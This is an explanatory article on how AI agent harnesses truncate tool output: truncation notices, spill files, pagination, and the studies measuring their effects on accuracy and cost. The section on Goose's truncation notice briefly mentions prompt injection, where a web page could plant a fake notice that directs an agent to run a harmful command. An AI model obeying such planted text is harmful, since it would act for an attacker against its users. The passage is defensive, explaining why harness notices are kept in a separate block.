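A somewhat higher limit would not have helped. The 6,000-character limit let through 30 records of new processes, at about 200 characters each, so all 118 records probably took up about 23,600 characters. A limit of 20,000 would have more than tripled the text delivered but still left out the running containers.

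### Accuracy in the 720 runs

The agent's accuracy split the same way. On each of two test applications, it scored 40 to 55 out of 60 on faults that started a new process and 0 to 24 out of 60 on faults in containers that were already running.

The match is striking, but it could have another explanation. The researchers first attributed the gap to the limits of what kernel recordings can show, and a fault in a long-running container may be harder to find even with complete data. Comparing the agent before and after the repair wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers released two new analysis tools alongside the repair.

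### The controlled experiment

To tell these explanations apart, Sehgal and colleagues started from the repaired harness and put the old defects back one at a time. They kept the agent, model, tools and task the same, and wrote down their predictions before each round of runs.

The recordings came from a coding agent working under resource limits. The researchers knew the cause of each fault. Some causes were already running when the recording began, and others started partway through. Recordings without a fault served as controls. Every run began with the same one-line description of the symptoms.

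| Configuration | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Repaired | Cuts by whole rows and passes on findings automatically |
| Fixed-length cut | Brings back the original cut |
| Fixed-length cut, reversed | Brings back the original cut and writes the JSON fields in reverse order |
| Reversed order only | Writes the fields in reverse order without cutting them |
| Other single defects | Brings back one of three other defects |
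| All defects | Brings back all the defects, to match the original harness |

The three other defects can also make an agent miss evidence or waste effort. The agent splits its work into subtasks, called workers, each with its own step limit. In an earlier set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at that limit. Another 98 passed nothing to the part of the agent that writes the verdict, which treated the missing output as a sign that they had found nothing. The remaining defect concerned old conversation history. When the researchers let the harness keep 150,000 characters of it instead of 80,000, one test run used 545,000 tokens instead of 303,000. A reviewer who finds a truncated result in a failed run should check for problems like these before attributing the failure to truncation.

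All 145 runs finished. For each type of fault, a configuration normally had five recordings with three runs on each. An answer counted as correct only if the agent named the culprit in its answer field. The researchers' first scoring program accepted any mention of the culprit, which gave one configuration 14 out of 15 instead of 2. They found the mistake after 46 runs and replaced the program.

These are the results for culprits that started during the recording. Every column except the first is a median per run:

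| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | 5% more |
| Fixed-length cut, reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | 14% more |
| Reversed order only | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | 12% fewer |

Yield is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran. The agent recorded about 11 findings per run with or without the cut, but it needed 18 computations in the repaired version and 36 with the reversed cut.

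The agent still found the culprit, but it made 28% more tool calls with the original cut and 43% more with the reversed one. The paper's abstract leads with the 43%, although the harness never used reversed fields outside the experiment. The fairest baseline for the reversed cut is the configuration that reverses the fields without cutting the output. Against that baseline, which had only 10 runs, tool calls rose by 58% and input tokens by about 30%.

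Harnesses limit output largely to save tokens, but here the limit increased token use. Input grew more slowly than the number of calls because truncated results are short. Input averaged roughly 10,700 tokens per call in the repaired version and 8,500 with the reversed cut.

The penalty might be larger for other agents. In the coding runs Kumar and Pandey analysed, the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of tool outputs explained 4%. Cost grew roughly as the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run with 43% more turns would cost about 55% more. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. The pattern also comes from comparing different runs, so it doesn't show what would happen if truncation added turns to a particular run.

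A perfect score in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, or lower if the three runs on each recording tend to succeed or fail together. The table also reports no cut results for the repaired version, so the experiment may have compared a fixed-length cut with nearly complete results. If so, it doesn't show whether cutting the same amount by whole rows saves the agent any work.

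### A failed prediction

The researchers had expected reversing the fields to reduce accuracy, because it moved the list of new processes, which included the culprit, to the end, where the cut would delete it. According to the traces, the culprit was missing from every listing the model received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs.

The agent found the culprit through its own calculations. The culprit was the busiest process in the recording, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it was near the top of every table the agent sorted. Truncation that keeps the beginning of an output would probably keep the culprit's row.

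Sehgal and colleagues replaced their prediction with the rule that truncation makes an agent do extra work if it has another way to get the answer, and may prevent it from getting the answer if it doesn't.

The agent had no other obvious way to find the slow service in the 21-container deployment. The service was one of five Java containers that each produced about 1.4% of kernel events, so sorting by activity would not have singled it out.

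In ordinary software work, an agent is more likely to recover lost output when the remaining output shows that something is missing. Suppose an agent runs a test suite and the harness removes the failure on line 500 of the log but keeps the final count of failures. The count gives the agent a reason to look again, and it can find the line with one more command. But if a build succeeds and the harness removes a warning about a security setting, nothing else in the output would lead the agent to search for it.

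Truncation can mislead a reviewer who rates an agent's efficiency. An agent that makes 76 tool calls to reach an answer that another agent reaches in 48 looks disorganised, but it may have spent the extra calls working around results that its harness had truncated.

The rule is only half tested. The researchers formulated it after seeing the results, and the results table covers only culprits that started during the recording. For culprits that might have no second route, three early attempts to show a loss of accuracy failed because the repaired agent could not find the culprit reliably either.

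### Evidence that a cut can cost the answer

A fourth attempt used the recording from the 21-container deployment. This time the researchers gave the workers more steps and made sure the repaired version never cut a record in half. The repaired agent named the slow service in three of six runs. The agent with the fixed-length cut failed to name it in any of its five runs, each of which had between 10 and 14 broken results.

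The direction of the difference fits the rule, but 11 runs is a very small sample. If truncation made no difference, all three correct answers would still land in the repaired group by chance about 12% of the time. Every run also used the same recording of a single fault. Half the repaired runs failed too, for reasons the researchers found were unrelated to missing data.

The evidence for lost accuracy is therefore a large gap in the 720 runs, which has another possible explanation, and a controlled comparison too small to be conclusive. Sehgal and colleagues call the question open. Deleting all the records of a culprit probably makes an agent miss the answer at least sometimes, but their results give no estimate of how often.

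The researchers also acknowledge that the study is narrow. It covers one harness, one kind of task and one model, and they wrote the defective truncation themselves. In the main experiment they lowered the output limit so that it would truncate smaller recordings. They didn't test a coding agent that edits software and runs its tests.

The paper's account of why teams overlook such losses is partly convincing. A nearly empty context window does suggest that nothing is missing. Better instructions can also hide the problem. When the researchers gave the agent a written procedure, it reached the same verdict using 35% as many tokens, and a team that saw such an improvement might stop looking for the cause.

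They also argue that the loss hardly affects running time, because two coding agents they measured spent a median of 84% of their time waiting for the model. That seems to be evidence against their claim, since more tool calls usually mean more model calls and a longer wait.

### Other tests of shortened output

Few experiments compare limits on how much of a tool's output a model initially receives. Arjmandi's comparison was inconclusive because the records did not show whether the lower limit had cut anything. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* found that moving output into a file can also reduce accuracy, but in that study the full text remained available to the agent.

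A test in *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for agents that answer hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, comes closer. The agents normally received only the first 512 tokens of each document that a search returned. The researchers then gave two models a tool for opening whole documents:

| Model | Accuracy, previews only | Accuracy with the document tool | Documents opened per question |
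|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42% | 43.61% | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36% | 11.69% | 0.27 |

With short previews, GPT-4.1 appears to have lost about eight percentage points that it could recover by reading further. This agrees with the rule about second routes. The model also searched more often with the new tool, 10.03 times per question instead of 8.67. Qwen3-32B rarely opened a document and gained little.

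The previews could reduce accuracy by more than the test measured, because no version of the test delivered whole documents automatically. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, but it also didn't have to search for them. Both models are now old, and a current one might use the tool better.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of harness design, compared 176 combinations of model, benchmark and harness settings. All of them cut tool results at 24,000 characters, so the study doesn't test the effect of output limits. It did vary how the harness handled older results. In one group of settings, the harness replaced the text of old tool results with a short stub once the conversation approached the context window's limit. In another, it kept everything,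 and the run ended with an error if the window overflowed.

The table gives the share of 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified that each model solved:

| Model | 32k window, all kept | 32k window, old results removed | 128k window, all kept | 128k window, old results removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 20.6% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 43.0% | 40.2% | 44.4% |
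| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 51.4% | 59.8% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Removing old output helped a lot in the small window, where on average 78.7% of the runs that kept everything overflowed. In the large window only 8.7% overflowed, and the gain from removal was statistically significant for just one of the four models. Three of the four models also cost more per task with removal in the large window, partly because runs that overflow stop early and so cost less.

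Fan and colleagues also tested a version that let the model retrieve the removed text. Across 32 comparisons on two benchmarks, this version did better than plain removal in 15, worse in 14 and the same in three. The models rarely retrieved anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether the removed text would have been useful.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a milder treatment of old output. The harness delivered new results in full and always kept the latest four whole. Once the prompt filled half the context window, the harness kept only the beginning and end of older results. In one run, this shortened a 26,684-character result to 512 characters.

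On 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, an agent with a 20,480-token window solved 72 with this treatment and 43 without it. When the window was 262,144 tokens, the agent solved 101 with the treatment and 102 without it. The treatment also included responses to repeated failures and a few safeguards on commands, so Lewis could not attribute the gain to shortening alone.

With the large window, the harness may have shortened very little old output, so the result does not prove that shortening does no harm. Shortening began only when the prompt reached half the window, about 131,000 tokens, and fewer than 1% of runs filled the window. Arjmandi's test may have had the same weakness.

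The studies by Fan and Lewis also concern text that the model has already had a chance to read. By the time the harness removes an old result, the model may have copied the important line into a message or acted on it. The model can't do either if the harness cuts that line before the model first reads the result, so success in removing old output is poor evidence that a low limit on new output is safe.

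Old output can contain information the agent still needs. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), the harness hid old tool results but normally left error messages visible. When it hid the errors too, failed attempts to open pages rose from 18.6% to 22.6% with a small Qwen model and from 20.4% to 24.6% with a larger one. The agents had lost the messages that would have helped them correct a malformed request. Error messages are often short, so removing them saves few tokens, and the repeated mistakes may use more tokens than were saved.

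## Telling the model what was cut and giving it a way to the rest

A model that receives part of a result will look for the rest only if it can detect that something is missing. It usually does so from a truncation notice, if the harness adds one. Some notices have failed because the harness put them in the wrong place or they pointed to a file that didn't exist.

### Forms of notice

The simplest truncation notice is a bare marker such as `[TRUNCATED]`. A notice can also state how much text is missing or explain how to get it. Version 0.13.2 of Pi, a coding agent, introduced notices that do both, along with a limit of 2,000 lines or 50 KB on tool output. Some harnesses put the notice outside the output, either in a separate message, as the open-source agent Goose has done since March 2026, or in a field of a structured result.

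| Form | Example | What the model can work out |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Nothing, unless the cut left visible damage |
| Bare marker | `[TRUNCATED]` | Some text is missing |
| Marker with a count | `... (truncated 15000 chars) ...` (ToolRegistry) | How much is missing, and where |
| Marker with an instruction | `[Showing lines X-Y of Z. Use offset=N to continue]` (Pi) | Which lines are missing, and how to get them |
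| Separate message | The path of the saved output, in its own block (Goose) | The notice comes from the harness, not from the command |
| Structured field | `"_truncation":{"omitted_items":198,"omitted_chars":2970}` (ToolRegistry) | How much is missing, from a result that is still valid JSON |

A count of the omitted tokens or lines helps the model decide whether the rest is worth another call. A bare marker looks the same whether 13 tokens are missing or 200,000. Line numbers also show where the missing text was. If the notice states that the output shows lines 1,001 to 3,000 of 3,000, an agent looking for the first error in a build has to go back for the first 1,000 lines. The numbers must describe the text after every limit has been applied, which Codex's old notice of omitted lines did not do.

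Truncation notices add few tokens. Pydantic ends its truncation marker with `; rerun the original tool for the full output`, which is 45 characters, or about 11 tokens. Even if the model re-reads those tokens on 80 later calls, they total under 900 tokens, billed at the discounted price for cached text.

A truncation marker may itself be left out to meet the character limit. Pydantic AI counts the marker towards the limit, and if there isn't room for both a piece of the output and a complete marker, it keeps only the output. The same can happen when a developer reserves the last few lines of a log and the marker would displace them. Truncation can therefore become silent at the tightest limits, where the most text is missing. ToolRegistry has a similar problem when its `_truncation` field doesn't fit. It cuts the JSON as ordinary text, and the result may no longer be valid.

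When two limits apply one after the other, the model can get two notices that refer to different texts. In one of Pydantic's sample configurations, the command tool keeps at most 100,000 characters, and the harness then moves any result of 20,000 characters or more into a spill file. If a log has 240,000 characters, the command tool removes 140,000, the spill file holds the rest, and the model gets a preview of that file. The preview can contain both the command tool's notice and the spill notice, and Pydantic warns that the command tool's notice describes the saved file, not the preview. An agent that reads the whole file will recover everything the preview left out, but none of the 140,000 characters removed earlier.

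A later cut can also delete an earlier notice. If the command tool adds its notice at the end of the output and the harness then keeps only the first 10,000 characters, the notice disappears.

### A notice that looked like command output

When a command printed more than 2,000 lines or 50 kB, Goose saved the full output to a temporary file. It appended a notice to the preview with the file's path and advice to read the file with `head`, `tail` or `sed`. The preview was in the `stdout` field of a JSON object, so the notice appeared in the same field as the command's own output.

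According to *deliver truncation notice as separate content block* (2026), a code change that Goose merged on 26 March, the model treated the truncation notice as part of the data and ignored its advice. The change moved the notice to a separate block. It also addressed a simpler problem, the lack of `head`, `tail` and `sed` on Windows.

The model had some reason to read the notice as data, because a command can print anything. The log of an earlier agent's run may contain old truncation notices with paths that no longer exist, and a web page could include a fake notice that directs the agent to run a harmful command. A model that obeyed every instruction in a tool's output would be easy to attack, so it needs some other sign that a notice comes from the harness. Putting the notice in a separate block can provide that sign.

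The software between the tool and the model may drop a separate block. Claude Code used to do this with errors from tool servers, and some of the frameworks Patodiya tested did it with structured data, so a notice in a second block or a separate field could disappear in the same way. Developers can check by looking for the notice in the final request.

### A notice for a file that was never saved

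Pi's command tool keeps the end of a long output and adds a notice with the path of a file containing the full output. For some outputs, the notice contained `undefined` instead of a path. A session transcript on Traces shows an agent finding the cause while working on Pi's issue 2852.

Pi shortened an output when it exceeded either 2,000 lines or 50 KB, but saved it only when it exceeded 50 KB. The session's test case was `seq 3000`, a command that prints the numbers from 1 to 3,000 on separate lines:

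| Output | Size | Shortened | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines of 35 bytes | 35,000 bytes | no | no, and no need |
| 2,000 lines of 35 bytes | 70,000 bytes | yes | yes |
| `seq 3000` | 13,893 bytes | yes | no |

The fault affected outputs with more than 2,000 lines that averaged less than about 25 bytes each, such as lists of numbers or short file names. A typical test log has longer lines and reaches 50 KB before it reaches 2,000 lines, so a developer who tried the feature on an ordinary log would have found the file at the path given in the notice.

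The developer in the session asked whether the lines were missing only from the display. They no longer existed anywhere, so the agent could get them back only by running the command again. The fix makes Pi save the full output whenever it shortens it, and a test runs `seq 3000` and checks for the saved file. A second piece of code that ran commands had the same defect, which was also fixed in the session.

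The gap in Cursor that a user reported in *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool* also comes from separate thresholds for cutting and saving output. A harness can avoid this fault by saving the file first and putting a path in the notice only if the save operation returned it. An automated test can produce outputs just above and below each limit, open the file named in each notice and compare its length with the stated count.

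### What agents do after a cut

The best figures on how agents respond to a truncation notice come from Kumar and Pandey's analysis of 600 coding runs. They classified the agent's next tool call after each notice as a narrower query, an identical retry, an end to the run or none of these. Of the 518 notices, 468 included guidance, such as advice to narrow the search with `grep -n`, and the other 50 only marked the cut.

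Agents narrowed the query in 76.9% of next actions after a notice with guidance, compared with 44.0% after a bare marker. No agent repeated the identical command, and only one of the 468 notices with guidance was immediately followed by the end of the run.

The difference is 32.9 percentage points. Treating every notice as an independent case gives this rough 95% interval:

$$0.329 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.769 \times 0.231}{468} + \frac{0.440 \times 0.560}{50}} = 0.329 \pm 0.143$$

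The true difference could therefore be from about 19 to 47 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of bare markers. The interval should be somewhat wider, because the 518 notices came from only 367 runs, and responses within a run are likely to resemble each other.

Even a precise difference would not show that guidance caused the narrowing, because nobody assigned the two kinds of notice at random. The harness determined which notice an agent got, and this may have depended on the tool or the kind of output. The runs came from two harnesses and two models, and Kumar and Pandey don't break the figures down by either. Suppose agents in one harness narrowed 77% of the time with either kind of notice, and agents in the other 44% of the time. If the first harness always gave guidance and the second never did, the results would match these even though guidance had no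 effect.

It is also unclear how much of the narrowing was a response to the cut. Agents often follow a broad search with a more specific one, even when they receive every match. Kumar and Pandey give no rate for long outputs that arrived whole, so the 44% has no baseline. They also didn't check whether the narrower query found the missing text. They say the result suggests that guidance helps, and they recommend that a harness that deletes output should mark the deletion and provide a way to retrieve the text. This is sensible advice even if the real effect is much smaller than 33 points, because guidance adds only a few tokens.

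### Logs with no request for a second page

By contrast, Petrova and colleagues report in *Agents Don't Paginate* (August 2026) that no agent in their logs ever asked for the next part of a long response. They run middleware that connects coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI to seven online services, including code hosts and project trackers. Its responses are often too long. For example, 28% of requests for the changes in a proposed code merge returned more than 8,000 tokens. An agent that receives the first part of such a response can request the next by sending a cursor, a value that marks where to continue.

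The paper doesn't give the number of responses that were too long, so a reader can't tell how much the absence of requests proves. With 100 such responses, there would be a reasonable chance of seeing no requests even if the true rate were as high as 3%. With 1,000, that limit would be 0.3%. The paper also doesn't quote the middleware's notice, which would show how clearly the agents were told that a second page existed.

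If agents read only the first page, it seems important to put the right item at the top, and the researchers tested whether sorting helps. For each of 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, they ran a simple text search that returned up to 50 file paths. The file that the correct fix changes came first in 24.2% of the lists. Sorting each list by how many words a path shared with the problem description raised this to 35.0%. A more elaborate score, which also considered features such as the file's age and folder depth, reached only 30.2%.

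The improved ranking did not lead to better answers. Five models each received the lists for 100 problems and had to name the file that needed fixing. On these problems, sorting raised the first-place rate from 50% to at least 70%, but each model's accuracy changed by only −2.8 to +2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. Petrova and colleagues conclude that a model can find the right file anywhere in the text it receives, so what matters is whether the file is included.

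The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The prompt told the models to ignore the order of the list, which would weaken any effect of ranking. The lists were also short enough that most models probably received most of them whole. A path such as `django/contrib/admin/options.py` has 31 characters, so 50 paths of that length need about 400 tokens, and the smallest budget in the test was 1,000. The researchers also chose the 100 problems so that the right file was always in the search results. The test shows that order within a short list made little difference, but it doesn't measure what happens when the right file is on a page that the agent never requests.

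The zero rate may be specific to this middleware. Two other teams shared statistics from their own Claude Code logs. In the larger set, the original first-place rate was 35.4%, close to the 36.7% in the middleware's logs. The researchers report in the main text that the zero rate does not carry over to the other teams' logs, but they clarify in an appendix that they could not verify it there, so those logs neither confirm nor contradict it.

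### Why both findings can be right

Kumar and Pandey count how often the agent narrows its query, while Petrova and colleagues count how often it requests a second page. If a search returns 200 files and the agent receives the first 50, it might search again in the `auth` folder only, which narrows the query without requesting a second page. An agent that always did this would score 100% in Kumar and Pandey's study and zero in Petrova and colleagues' study.

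The agents also had different options. About nine in ten of the notices in Kumar and Pandey's runs recommended a specific next step, and the agents had a command line, which made it easy to narrow a search. For an agent with 200 unsorted matches, a better search is often more efficient than reading the next 50.

This may not explain the whole difference. Petrova and colleagues write that after a truncated response the agent goes directly to its next step of reasoning or editing, but they give no figures for what those steps were. If their description is generally true, narrower queries were rare as well, and the two groups of agents really did behave differently. The models differed too, since Kumar and Pandey studied two open-weight models, while most programs that use the middleware usually run commercial ones.

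In the BrowseComp-Plus test, GPT-4.1 often opened whole documents when given a tool to do so, but Qwen3-32B rarely did. A developer can't assume that an agent will request the next page, so the first page should contain the text the agent is most likely to need. For a test run, that usually includes the end of the output.

### Four ways back to the missing text

| Way back | Cost | How it can fail |
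|---|---|---|
| Next page | One model call per page | The agent doesn't ask, or the list changes between pages |
| Spill file | Storage, and one call per read or search | The file is missing or off limits, or the agent doesn't open it |
| Narrower query | One call, usually with a short result | The agent has to know what to look for |
| Rerun | The command's full running time, and any side effects | The output changes, or the same limit cuts it again |

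### Pages

*STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) proposes a rule called page safety, under which no tool truncates silently. Stratum is a memory system that stores what coding agents learn about a project. Each of its responses includes the page number, the total number of pages, a `has_more` field, the agent's remaining token budget and a hint, such as "Page 2/3; create() is on this ..." An agent looking for the `create()` function then doesn't need to read page 3.

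The rule is clear and easy to implement, but it has not been tested on its own. The researchers gave agents eight real bugs to diagnose, with up to three attempts at each. Agents that inherited notes from an earlier session named the right file in 21 of 24 attempts, compared with 6 of 24 for agents without notes. Both groups had the same tools and page information, so the difference is evidence that the notes helped but doesn't show whether the paging did.

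Reading a whole output page by page is expensive because each page takes another call, and the model re-reads the conversation on every call. The harness in *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) delivers the first 20,000 characters of a long output and offers the rest in segments of 15,000, so an agent that wants all of a 100,000-character output has to make six more calls. In a conversation of 119,000 tokens, the median in the *TraceLab* sessions, re-reading for those calls would cost about 16 cents at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier. Adding the whole output at once would have cost about 14 cents, so paging saves money only if the agent stops early.

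A live list can also shift between requests. If a server returns posts 1 to 100 and someone then deletes post 40, the old post 101 moves up to position 100. When the agent asks for posts 101 to 200, it misses that post, and nothing in either page shows that a post is missing.

ProgramDistill avoids this by saving each output and dividing it into pages. In this benchmark, agents have to rebuild missing features of web applications by operating a working copy in a browser. An agent can reread an old observation from the saved pages, even after the harness has dropped it from the conversation. Otherwise, the agent might have to repeat a click or resubmit a form to see it again, which could change the application's data. Kim and colleagues compared models and left the effect of such harness choices to future work, so their results don't show how much the saved pages helped.

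### Spill files

By default, Pydantic's add-on saves any tool result of 10,000 characters or more to a file and gives the model a preview, the file's location and the name of a tool for reading it. The model can read a range of lines or search for exact text. A search returns up to 20 matching lines at a time, each with its line number and two lines on either side. If there are more matches, the response includes the place to continue from.

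For the 1,000-line test log, a search for the word `FAILED` would return lines 498 to 502 in one call, about 175 characters instead of 35,000. The search works only if the agent guesses the right word. If the log has `AssertionError` on line 500 and no `FAILED` anywhere, the agent gets no matches and may conclude that the tests passed.

By default, Pydantic AI saves structured results as JSON on a single line, so a tool that reads by line returns everything on the first page, up to its limit of 50,000 characters. The developer can instead choose a format with one record per line, which lets the agent read or search individual records. The reading tools' results are exempt from the 10,000-character rule, because otherwise reading a long part of a spill file would create another spill file.

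Pydantic's documentation describes several ways the saved text can be unavailable to the agent. If the workspace is read-only, the save fails and the harness truncates the output instead. If the agent has general file tools, the notice tells it to use those, but the developer's access rules may block the folder that holds the spill files, so the agent has the correct path but can't open the file.

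The saved file may also be deleted before anyone reads it. When a developer turns on saving in ToolRegistry, the library keeps long results for 24 hours, up to a total of 64 MiB, and deletes the oldest first. That is enough space for 79 outputs the size of the largest PHREEQC report. When several customers share a system, one customer's results can cause another's to be deleted. An agent will usually return to a file within minutes, but a reviewer who opens the trace two days later will find only the identifier of a deleted file.

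### Narrower queries and reruns

A narrower query needs no saved file and usually returns a short result. It works best for searches and file reads, which an agent can repeat without changing anything. It is less reliable for tests, because some tests fail only after others have run and may pass when the agent runs them alone. A narrower query also returns only what the agent asked for, so it won't reveal an unexpected warning in the middle of a build log.

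Running the same command again doesn't recover the missing text, because the new output is about as long and the same limit cuts it again. Pydantic's notices nevertheless recommend rerunning the command whenever the harness has truncated or summarised a result without saving it. A better notice would also describe how to change the command, for example by sending the output to a file or asking for a smaller range.

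The advice does make sense for old results. Fan and colleagues use a similar message, `Re-read or re-run to get it again`, when their harness removes an output that the model received earlier. A new call then returns what the model first saw, as long as the file or program hasn't changed.

Rerunning a command to see the output that was cut often gives a different result. If an agent edits the code after a test run, a second run tests the new code, and the missing part of the first log is lost. Unstable tests cause the same problem without any edit. A test that fails one time in five will probably pass on the rerun, so the agent won't see the error message it was looking for. Long test suites also take time to repeat, and a command that sends an email or places an order should not run twice. For commands like these, the harness should save the output the first time.

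### Recovery tools that agents leave unused

A reliable way to recover cut output helps only if the agent uses it. One version of Fan and colleagues' harness replaced old results with a short note giving the number of missing lines and characters and the command for recalling the original. Agents never used recall in 36 of the 64 experimental settings where it was available. They averaged 0.54 recall calls per task with the smallest context window and 0.007, or about one call in every 140 tasks, with the largest.

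The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, made most of the recalls. In the setting with the heaviest use, it made more than four recall calls per task, and its solve rate was 3.37 percentage points lower than without the tool. That benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the difference is three tasks and may be due to chance.

These figures probably understate the agents' need for the text. The note also gave them the option of rereading the file or rerunning the command, neither of which the recall count includes. The agents had also already read the text that the harness removed, so they had less reason to retrieve it than a model that has never seen it.

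Clear instructions can change this behaviour, as they did in the PHREEQC study when the prompt told GPT-5.2 which file to rely on.
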